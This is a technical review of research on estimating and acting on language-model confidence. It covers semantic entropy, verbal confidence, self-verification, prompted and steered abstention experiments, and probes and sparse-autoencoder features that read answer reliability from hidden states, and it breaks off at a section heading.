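To compute semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose seven out of ten answers to the question about the West German Chancellor name Willy Brandt in various wordings, two name Adenauer and one names Kurt Georg Kiesinger. The entropy is then 0.80, using natural logarithms. Grouping by meaning prevents "Brandt" and "It was Willy Brandt" from counting as a disagreement. This method requires the most computation of any in the table because the model has to answer every question many times. It also misses errors that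 the model repeats. If all ten answers name Adenauer, the entropy is 0, which indicates the highest possible confidence.

Verbal confidence works with any model that can reply. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. They also asked for a number from 0 to 100. But a scale with more steps doesn't guarantee finer scores. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark of hard science and mathematics problems, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers, so a threshold can separate very few of them.

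### Self-verification against likelihood

Phalod tested whether the second pass of P(True), which the paper calls self-verification, is worth running. Five small open-weight models answered questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The scores ranked differently on the two benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which self-verification worked best.

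| Benchmark | Score | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | mean log-likelihood | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | self-verification | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | summed log-likelihood | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | mean log-likelihood | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
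| TruthfulQA | self-verification | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | summed log-likelihood | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the model was wrong on 39.8 per cent of questions when it picked its answers by mean log-likelihood. Withholding the 20 per cent of answers with the lowest mean log-likelihood reduced the error rate among the remaining answers only to 36.9 per cent. Using self-verification to choose which answers to withhold reduced it to 27.1 per cent, and a perfect signal would have reduced it to 24.8 per cent.

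Summed log-likelihood has an even lower error rate at that coverage, 23.5 per cent. Even a perfect signal could not have achieved this on the answers that self-verification checked. The sum and the mean sometimes pick different options, and Phalod graded each likelihood score on the answers it picked, while self-verification checked the answers picked by the mean. Summed log-likelihood must therefore have picked the right answer more often than the mean did, on at least 61.2 per cent of questions. The comparison is fair for an operator choosing a complete system, but it doesn't show which score is better at spotting errors. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROCs suggest that self-verification is better at this.

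On TruthfulQA, summed log-likelihood does better on every measure in the table and needs no second pass. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning in its own answer but miss a fluent falsehood. That would fit these results, because a model that has learned a misconception will tend to confirm it when asked. But Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

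Results for self-verification were more mixed with the other models. It also clearly beat mean log-likelihood on ARC-Challenge with Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with AUROCs of about 0.76. But with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. That model got only 28 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions right, so the scoring method may not have suited it. On TruthfulQA, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama had an AUROC of 0.36, meaning it usually gave wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones.

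The wording of the check also mattered. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, asking the model whether the proposed answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.548, while describing the task as auditing an answer gave 0.620. Mean log-likelihood gave 0.611. An operator would need graded questions from the intended use to find out which wording helps, if either does.

Phalod also tried the margin, the entropy score and a rescaled mean log-likelihood. None consistently matched self-verification on ARC-Challenge or summed log-likelihood on TruthfulQA. The study didn't test semantic entropy.

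### Giving the model a way to decline

Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment on what happens when the model itself decides whether to abstain. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test by having another model write three wrong options per question: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". They used 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for the experiment. The main results come from GPT-4o, with Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B for comparison, and all four had to answer without reasoning first.

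In the first phase, the models could not decline to answer, and GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw option scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant that best matched the probabilities to accuracy on the calibration questions. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which shows how overconfident the raw probabilities were.

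With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers rank across questions, although the paper treats the ranking as unchanged. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, and another has 0.57, 0.43, 0 and 0. The first has the higher top probability, but scaling with a temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.40 and 0.54, which reverses the order. Calibrating a multiple-choice score this way can therefore change which answers a threshold withholds.

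The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. The prompt instructed the models to choose it if no answer seemed clearly correct, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Accuracy with no option to decline | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
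| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

The last column follows from the shares of right and wrong answers. (For Gemma and Qwen, the paper's text gives 60.5 and 73.1 per cent, which don't match its own shares.)

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose by only 5.4 percentage points. If its underlying answers had stayed the same as in the first phase, about 60 per cent of the answers it withheld would have been right, so its rejection precision would be about 40 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for withholding answers at random. These figures are approximate because the additional option changed some answers. The option GPT-4o chose in the first phase was still the most probable of the four real ones on 82 per cent of the questions.

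A fair comparison would set a threshold on GPT-4o's own probabilities so that it also answered 43.4 per cent of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues don't report this, but we can make a rough estimate from the AUROC of those probabilities, which is 0.746. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, selective accuracy at that coverage would be about 82 per cent. The real figure may be quite different, because two signals with the same AUROC can have different accuracies at the same coverage. The option to decline would match the threshold only if the real figure were 13 points lower than this estimate.

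The main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's calibrated probabilities, much higher than the 0.746 in the supplement. The higher figure is reported with the calibration questions, and the lower one comes from the 1,000 questions of the experiment. The other models show the same gap, with 0.81 against 0.63 for Gemma, 0.83 against 0.68 for DeepSeek and 0.89 against 0.70 for Qwen. Both sets have 1,000 questions from the same source, so differences of 15 to 19 points in all four models are too large and too regular to be chance. The paper doesn't explain them. The higher figures may come from ranking all the options of every question, which is easier because some options, like "Golden Gate", are obviously wrong. The lower figures agree with Kumaran's later paper, where the AUROC of calibrated probabilities ranges from 0.62 to 0.80 across four models and two benchmarks, and they are the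 better guide to how well a threshold would work.

### The implicit threshold

Did the models decline the questions on which they had been least confident? Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts whether a model declines a question from its calibrated confidence C in the first phase and the question's difficulty D:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁C + β₂D)))

The researchers measured difficulty as the share of 20 repeated runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. They treat the confidence level at which a model's fitted probability of abstaining is one half as its implicit threshold. This threshold was about 77 per cent for GPT-4o, 74 for DeepSeek, 68 for Qwen and 38 for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure depends on which other variables are in the equation, as the coefficients listed for confidence alone give a threshold of 56 per cent.

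The threshold was also soft. Near it, a 10-point increase in GPT-4o's confidence lowered the probability of declining by only about 12 points, so the model declined many questions above the threshold and answered many below it. A program applying a 77 per cent threshold to the same score would have answered every question above it and declined every question below it.

Confidence, measured from GPT-4o's token probabilities in the first phase, was about ten times as strong a predictor of declining as question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. But it was still a weak predictor. A statistical model using confidence alone scored 0.106 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming a constant rate of declining and 1 is perfect prediction.

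### Steering the decision

In the third phase, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. *Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. To build the vector, they took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt in each group and subtracted one average from the other.

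They then ran Gemma on 500 other questions, adding the vector or its negative at various strengths. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28 per cent of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it declined 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Steering therefore lets an operator adjust coverage, which the plain option to decline doesn't. But cutting coverage by about 60 points, from 93 to 33.5 per cent, raised accuracy on the answered questions by only 5.5 points, from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent. The vector changed how often Gemma declined far more than it improved its choice of which questions to decline.

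Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the vector's effect to a shift of probability between the option to decline and the real options, and 26 per cent to a change in how confidence translates into declining. They take the first figure as evidence that confidence drives the decision, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than every real option. Shifting probability between declining and the real options is therefore almost the same as changing the decision. The experiment does establish that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls how readily it declines.

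### Telling the model where to draw the line

An operator who has set a confidence threshold based on how harmful a wrong answer would be could put it in the prompt. The fourth phase tested this with thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The prompt told each model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise pick the fifth option, which would refer the question to an all-knowing model.

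All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. The following figures come from curves the researchers fitted to each model's decisions, as in the second phase, but with the stated threshold as an additional input. The tipping point is the stated threshold at which a model is equally likely to decline or answer, given its calibrated confidence in the first phase.

| | Tipping point at 80% confidence | Tipping point at 60% confidence | Rise in the threshold that takes declining from 20% to 80% |
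|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | 80 | 60 | 0 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 55 | 109 points |
| Qwen 80B | 67 | 37 | 81 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 40 | 46 points |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 10 | 86 points |

When GPT-4o's confidence was 60 per cent, it declined to answer about half the time, even when the prompt told it to decline only below 10 per cent. DeepSeek's tipping points were close to where they should be, but how often it declined hardly changed around them. Its threshold would have to rise by 109 points, more than the whole scale, for it to go from declining 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent.

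Part of the mismatch may arise because the model's silent rating, which nobody can observe, may differ from the calibrated probability. Whatever the cause, an operator who states a threshold in the prompt can make these models more or less cautious, but won't get the error rate that the threshold implies. Raising the threshold by 10 points increased GPT-4o's selective accuracy by about 1.1 points.

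The prompt's wording again made a large difference. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5 per cent of the questions at every threshold below 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 100. They ran the main test with the paraphrase that produced the most declining at that threshold, so Gemma's row in the table reflects a prompt chosen for how well Gemma followed it.

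The researchers also read GPT-4o's option probabilities with a threshold in the prompt. Those probabilities already reflected the instruction, so adding the stated threshold did little to improve predictions of whether GPT-4o would decline. For a confidence score to use outside the model, it is therefore better to use a prompt that doesn't mention declining.

### Verbal confidence and token probabilities as partial readings

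After the first phase, the models had also rated their answers on the ten-phrase scale. In every model, the ratings were worse than calibrated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. But they helped to predict which questions a model would decline, beyond what its probabilities predicted. For GPT-4o, adding the ratings raised the score for predicting which questions it would decline in the second phase from 0.153 to 0.215, with difficulty and topic already included. The correlation between the ratings and the probabilities was only 0.3 to 0.4.

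Kumaran and colleagues concluded that calibrated probability and verbal ratings each reflect part of a richer internal state. They tested this by training probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 58 per cent of the variation in calibrated probability and 39 per cent in the verbal ratings. Once the hidden state was known, neither measure appreciably helped predict the other.

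The result for the probabilities is unsurprising, since the model computes them from its activations at that token. The result for the verbal ratings is more interesting, because Gemma gave them in a separate run after seeing its own answer, but a state from before the answer partly predicted them. However, a probe trained on that state to predict whether the answer was right had an AUROC of 0.59 at best, slightly below that of the calibrated probabilities.

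### Commitment and correctness

If verbal ratings are poor at spotting errors but good at predicting what the model will decline, they may be measuring something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran's later paper, where models rated their answers and afterwards kept or withdrew them, pursues this. For any confidence signal, the *decision–truth gap* is

AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

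The first AUROC compares answers the model keeps with answers it withdraws, and the second compares right answers with wrong ones.

The test covered four models that didn't reason before answering, each on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. Across these eight combinations, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for ratings on the ten-phrase scale and from −0.05 to +0.25 for ratings from 0 to 100. For calibrated token probabilities, it ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and was mostly near zero. Removing the cautionary wording from the prompt made the models decline less often but didn't change this pattern.

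A positive gap doesn't by itself show that the ratings measure something besides correctness. Suppose a model's rating is a noisy estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, and the model withdraws every answer it rates below 50 per cent. The rating then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness only as well as the noise allows. The gap can therefore be large even though the rating is only an estimate of correctness.

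To test this, Kumaran used calibrated probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. He fitted a straight line predicting the verbal rating from that probability and kept only the part of the rating that the line did not explain. If ratings were noisy estimates of correctness, this remainder would be mostly noise and would predict nothing. Instead, it predicted the model's later decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. In several combinations, the model was more likely to withdraw answers with a lower remainder, although those answers were more likely to be right.

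In the reverse calculation, by contrast, the part of calibrated probability that did not overlap with the ratings still predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the decision (0.63).

The argument depends on calibrated probability capturing most of the evidence that the rating contains. Its AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 is far from perfect, so it could miss some of that evidence. If it did, the remainder of the rating should predict correctness at least a little, and across the eight combinations it didn't. For these models, an operator who can see token probabilities gains little from also asking for a rating. When Kumaran predicted correctness from both kinds of rating and the probabilities together, typically about 2 per cent of the explained variation came from a rating alone.

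For some reasoning models, a verbal rating may be the best single-pass output signal, even though it also leans towards what the model is ready to commit to. Kumaran ran the test on four reasoning models with four benchmarks, and the gap for verbal ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But the ratings predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had those probabilities. Once such a model has finished reasoning, the probability of its final answer token is often close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95 per cent of its length and read the option probabilities there. On hard questions from the benchmark SuperGPQA, Gemini 3 Flash often hadn't settled on an option by that point, and the AUROC was about 0.52. Reading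 the probabilities after the reasoning had ended raised it only to 0.58.

Kumaran looked for the same split inside Gemma 4 31B, in the hidden state just after its answer to a SimpleQA question and before any mention of declining. One probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether Gemma would later withdraw the answer. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached about 0.66, roughly what the two ratings and the token probabilities achieved together. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so moving a hidden state along one barely changes the other probe's reading.

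The decision to withdraw an answer also seemed to be made in advance. The hidden states formed two separate clusters along the first probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7 per cent of the answers, close to the 15.3 per cent that Gemma later withdrew.

Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along a vector tied to its verbal ratings. To build the vector, Kumaran subtracted the average hidden state of the 100 answers with the lowest ratings from that of the 100 with the highest, then removed the part it shared with a matching vector for token probabilities. Steering towards low ratings made Gemma withdraw more answers. Steering towards high ratings had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma withdrew few answers to begin with. Steering along the part of the token-probability vector not shared with the ratings vector also changed how often Gemma withdrew its answers, so the decision depends on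 both. In Gemma 3 27B, the two vectors were too similar to separate this way.

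## How a reliability score is read from internal representations

A probe is a formula that turns a hidden state into a score. To build one, a researcher needs access to a model's activations and a set of questions with known answers. The model answers the questions, and a person or program grades each answer. For every answer, the researcher saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, then fits the formula to some of the graded answers and tests it on the rest.

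In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) stored each example as a question, the model's answer and a label z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model would get different questions right. They left out refusals, so they trained their probes only on attempted answers.

### Fitting and testing a probe

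The usual formula is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total s into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and the weights were w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) with b = 0.3.

| Hidden state h | w · h + b | Score p |
|---|---|---|
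| (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 1.0, 1.5) | −0.6 | 0.35 |

A threshold of 0.5 would release the answer in the top row and withhold the other. If the withheld answer was right, the weights need to change. A simple fitting program adds a small multiple of (z − p)h to w and the same multiple of z − p to b. Here z − p is 0.65, so with a multiple of 0.1, the weights become (0.83, 0.56, −1.10), b becomes 0.36 and the answer's score rises to 0.42. The program repeats this over all the training answers until the scores stop improving.

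Hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything useful. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used hidden states of 2,560 numbers from Qwen3-4B and had about 355 of 444 programming tasks available for training at a time. With so many more numbers than tasks, some set of weights would almost certainly separate the passes from the failures even if a coin flip had assigned the labels, so only the results on held-out tasks are informative.

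Di Cicco had the model write a program for each task and tested the programs, 40 per cent of which passed. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco rescaled the hidden state's 2,560 numbers, reduced them to fewer directions that kept 95 per cent of their variation, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The average AUROC over 50 random splits into training and test tasks was 0.881.

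Researchers also have to choose the layer without looking at the test results, or the reported score will be too high. Di Cicco chose it using further splits within the training tasks. Layer 30 was the most common choice, in 16 of the 50 splits, but the layer made little difference, because AUROC in those further splits ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the eight layers tested. Orgad and colleagues usually got the best results from middle to later layers.

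A high AUROC can come from something simpler than a representation of correctness. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what remained. AUROC fell only to 0.842. A straight line can miss more complicated effects of length, but flexible models using only length did no better than 0.657, so length can't explain most of the result.

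Task difficulty might explain the probe's results, however. The tasks came with ratings from easy to hard, and Di Cicco didn't check whether the probe outperformed those ratings. The model also had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks need long programs. Predicting difficulty or program length would help an operator decide what to withhold, but neither would require the model to represent its own abilities. The study also covers only one model.

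### Reading the question alone

The idea of training a model to predict its own success goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added an output to Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the last token of the question.

For each TriviaQA question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was a 0.67 probability of "I know". On held-out questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output that made this prediction, so its hidden states could change to make the prediction easier, whereas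 a probe in the current sense leaves the model unchanged.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18 per cent for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. A high value doesn't always require knowledge, though, because some questions are easy to guess. If the question asks for any composite number from 1 to 100, a random guess is right about three quarters of the time.

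To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different text, on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model's P(IK) therefore reflected some information specific to that model, but the gap was small, at about 6 percentage points.

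In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes on unmodified models of 7 to 70 billion parameters could predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score, so the probe's signal overlaps with the model's own tendency to decline.

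Long reasoning makes correctness harder to predict with a question-only probe, because the model does much of its computation after reading the question. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.64 for a linear probe predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right. A small neural network reading the same kind of hidden state reached 0.76. The hidden states therefore contained some information about correctness that a weighted sum could not capture.

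### Reading at or after the answer

A probe that reads only the question gives the same score to every answer to it. If a model names Willy Brandt in one attempt and Konrad Adenauer in the next, that score can't be used to choose which answer to release. A probe placed at the answer can score the two differently, which makes it possible to choose between them.

Orgad and colleagues compared several positions in free-text responses. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word would change whether the response is right. The table gives AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models on trivia, mathematics and WinoBias, a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

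| Model | Reading position | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | end of question | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | last token of exact answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | last token of response | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

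The exact answer was the best position every time, with an advantage of 2 to 18 points over the end of the response. However, finding the exact answer in free text took a separate request to a language model.

The researchers then had Mistral write 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This gave higher accuracy than ordinary decoding on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 points for some kinds of TriviaQA question, mostly those where the model had no preference for the right answer. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about the individual answer, beyond the difficulty of the question.

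Another way to rule out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's score is to balance the training data. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, so the question alone can't predict the label. But the wrong answers come from the model's own output where possible, while the right ones don't have to, so a probe could partly learn to recognise text the model would have written.

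A probe applied to generated text may also respond to its wording. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on partly written responses by comparing a probe with a classifier given only the text. In one version of the analysis, the probe outperformed the classifier by 0.131 across all responses but by only 0.044 among responses to the same question, and the confidence interval for the smaller difference included zero. Much of the probe's advantage before the answer appeared may therefore have come from information about the question rather than the particular response.

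### Splitting a hidden state into features

A logistic regression assigns weights across the whole hidden state, so its score is hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead describes the state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from ordinary text, without labels for right and wrong answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs that others had trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. For a hidden state x, the encoder computes the feature activations a, and the decoder rebuilds the state from them:

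a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

where ‖a‖₀ is the number of active features. The λ term makes the SAE use as few features as it can while still rebuilding the state well.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, adds no constants, and has a threshold of 2.5 for each feature. For the state (1.8, 2.4), the encoder computes 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, so only the third feature is active. Multiplying its direction by 3.0 rebuilds the state exactly. For the state (3.0, 0.2), the encoder computes 3.0, 0.2 and 1.96, so only the first feature is active, and the decoder returns (3.0, 0).

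The 0.2 is lost in that second case. If it carried information about reliability, a dense probe could use it, but no feature would reflect it. In return, researchers can look up the texts that activate a feature and infer roughly what it represents. They still need graded or otherwise labelled examples to find the useful feature among thousands.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact about it wrong. They left out all other names.

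They then looked at the hidden state at the last token of each name. For every feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 80 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.75. To find features that worked for all four kinds of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four.

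The best features were in the middle layers. One unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", while its known-name counterpart was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also checked the features on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. These titles activated the unknown-name features more often and the known-name features less often.

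Adding the unknown-name direction to the hidden states made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. The model normally retrieves facts about a name through later layers' attention to it, and adding the direction reduced that attention. The additions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But removing the direction from the 2-billion-parameter model greatly reduced refusals, so the model seems to use it.

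A model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, so the researchers searched separately for features that distinguished right from wrong answers. They examined Gemma 2B's chat version just before it answered, excluding refusals. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on statements like "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it is plausibly a sign of missing information. A dense probe's weights alone could not have shown this.

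### Comparing layers

A researcher can also compare the text that each layer would have produced, rather than look for a direction in one layer. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) does this for tool calls, the commands through which a model operates other software. A wrong command can do damage, for example by deleting all of a user's files when the user asked to delete one.

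All layers of a model produce hidden states of the same size, so the multiplication that turns the last layer's state into token scores also works on earlier ones. Researchers call this the *logit lens*. MICE uses it as follows:

1. The model writes its tool call.
2. At each earlier layer, a program takes the highest-scoring token at every position, which gives a preliminary version of the call.
3. A separate language model measures how similar each version is to the final call.
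4. A classifier combines these similarities with the probability of the final call to estimate whether the call is right.

For a model with 32 layers, the classifier takes 31 similarities and one probability as input. Subramani and colleagues expected a tool call that developed gradually across the layers to be more reliable than one that changed sharply in the last few. They trained the classifier on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested it on 750 more, using three small Llama models.

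They scored the calls by the rule described earlier, which deducts L points for each wrong call. For comparison, they recalibrated the probability of the call on the same training data. With L = 1, a version of MICE using a random forest (an average over many decision trees) earned significantly more points than the recalibrated probability on all three models. With L = 9, it did so on two. With L = 1/9, there was no significant difference, since almost any call is worth making when the penalty is that small.

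The probability of the call was about three times as important as any other input to the random forest. A logistic regression did about as well with the probability alone as with all the inputs, but the random forest did much worse without the similarities between layers. Similarities from the later half of the layers helped it more than those from the earlier half.

### Wrong, unknown or unanswerable

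A probe's score depends on the probe's training labels. Di Cicco's labels marked programs as right or wrong, while Ferrando and colleagues' entity labels marked names as known or unknown. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used labels marking whether a passage contains the answer to a question about it.

They calculated a direction by subtracting averages:

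v = (average h for unanswerable questions) − (average h for answerable questions)

They did this at many layers and token positions just before the response. To choose one direction, they added each to the hidden states and measured how much this raised the model's probability of beginning to write "unanswerable", the reply the prompt requested when the passage had no answer. The score for a new question is w · h, where w is the chosen direction scaled to length 1.

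Subtracting averages ignores how widely the hidden states vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study a family of directions that corrects for this:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' averages, Σ describes the variation within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives nearly the same direction as the plain difference, and a smaller λ corrects more for the variation within the groups. Suppose each representation has two numbers, the group averages differ by 1 in both, and the numbers vary independently within each group with variances of 9 and 1. If the scores follow bell curves, the plain difference has an AUROC of 0.67. The fully corrected direction gives the noisier number a ninth of the other's weight and has an AUROC of 0.77.

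Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for detection was never the best for steering. The best steering directions were consistently closer to the plain difference. This may help explain why Lavi and colleagues' direction, a plain difference chosen for how well it steered the model, did slightly worse than a logistic regression on the kind of questions used to build it. Across four datasets, the direction's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 82.4 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The logistic regression scored 86.5 and 87.8 per cent, but its score usually fell more on other datasets.

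Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the apparent errors and judged that 26 were due to wrong labels. Scores also varied with the reason a question was unanswerable. With thresholds adjusted for each new dataset, the directions scored 71 to 79 per cent on questions without a settled answer, such as matters of opinion, but only 59 to 62 per cent on questions with a false premise.

The three targets can disagree about the same answer. In this table, the question about Barack Obama comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The other two questions come from the datasets that Lavi and colleagues used, with illustrative answers.

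| Question | Answer given | Subject known to the model? | Answer in the passage? | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was Barack Obama born? | Chicago | yes | no passage | no |
| When did the NBA add the three-point line? (with a passage about a soccer league) | 1979 | yes | no | yes |
| What event does the Greenleaf Cafe organise? (with a passage that names it) | Saturday Morning Miles | no | yes | yes |

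A system that withholds answers about unknown subjects would release the wrong answer about Obama and withhold the right one about the café. A system that withholds whatever the passage doesn't support would withhold the right answer about the NBA. Abstaining there would be correct if the operator wants answers only from the passage, but unnecessary if the user just wants the date.

Cheang and colleagues tested how often errors resemble the Obama example. They blocked the model's attention to the subject of each question and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed an error as driven by associations with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16 per cent) were in this class. The share was about 29 per cent for the most popular subjects.

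Existing detection methods distinguished the associated errors from right answers with AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. The sorting accounts for some of this gap, because it selected errors that resembled right answers on an internal measure. But the associated errors also resembled right answers in the strength of the subject's hidden state, which the sorting did not use.

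Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern after sorting questions by how a model answered them in 30 attempts. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the kind of error that semantic entropy misses.

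## Three internal features against the model's own "I don't know"

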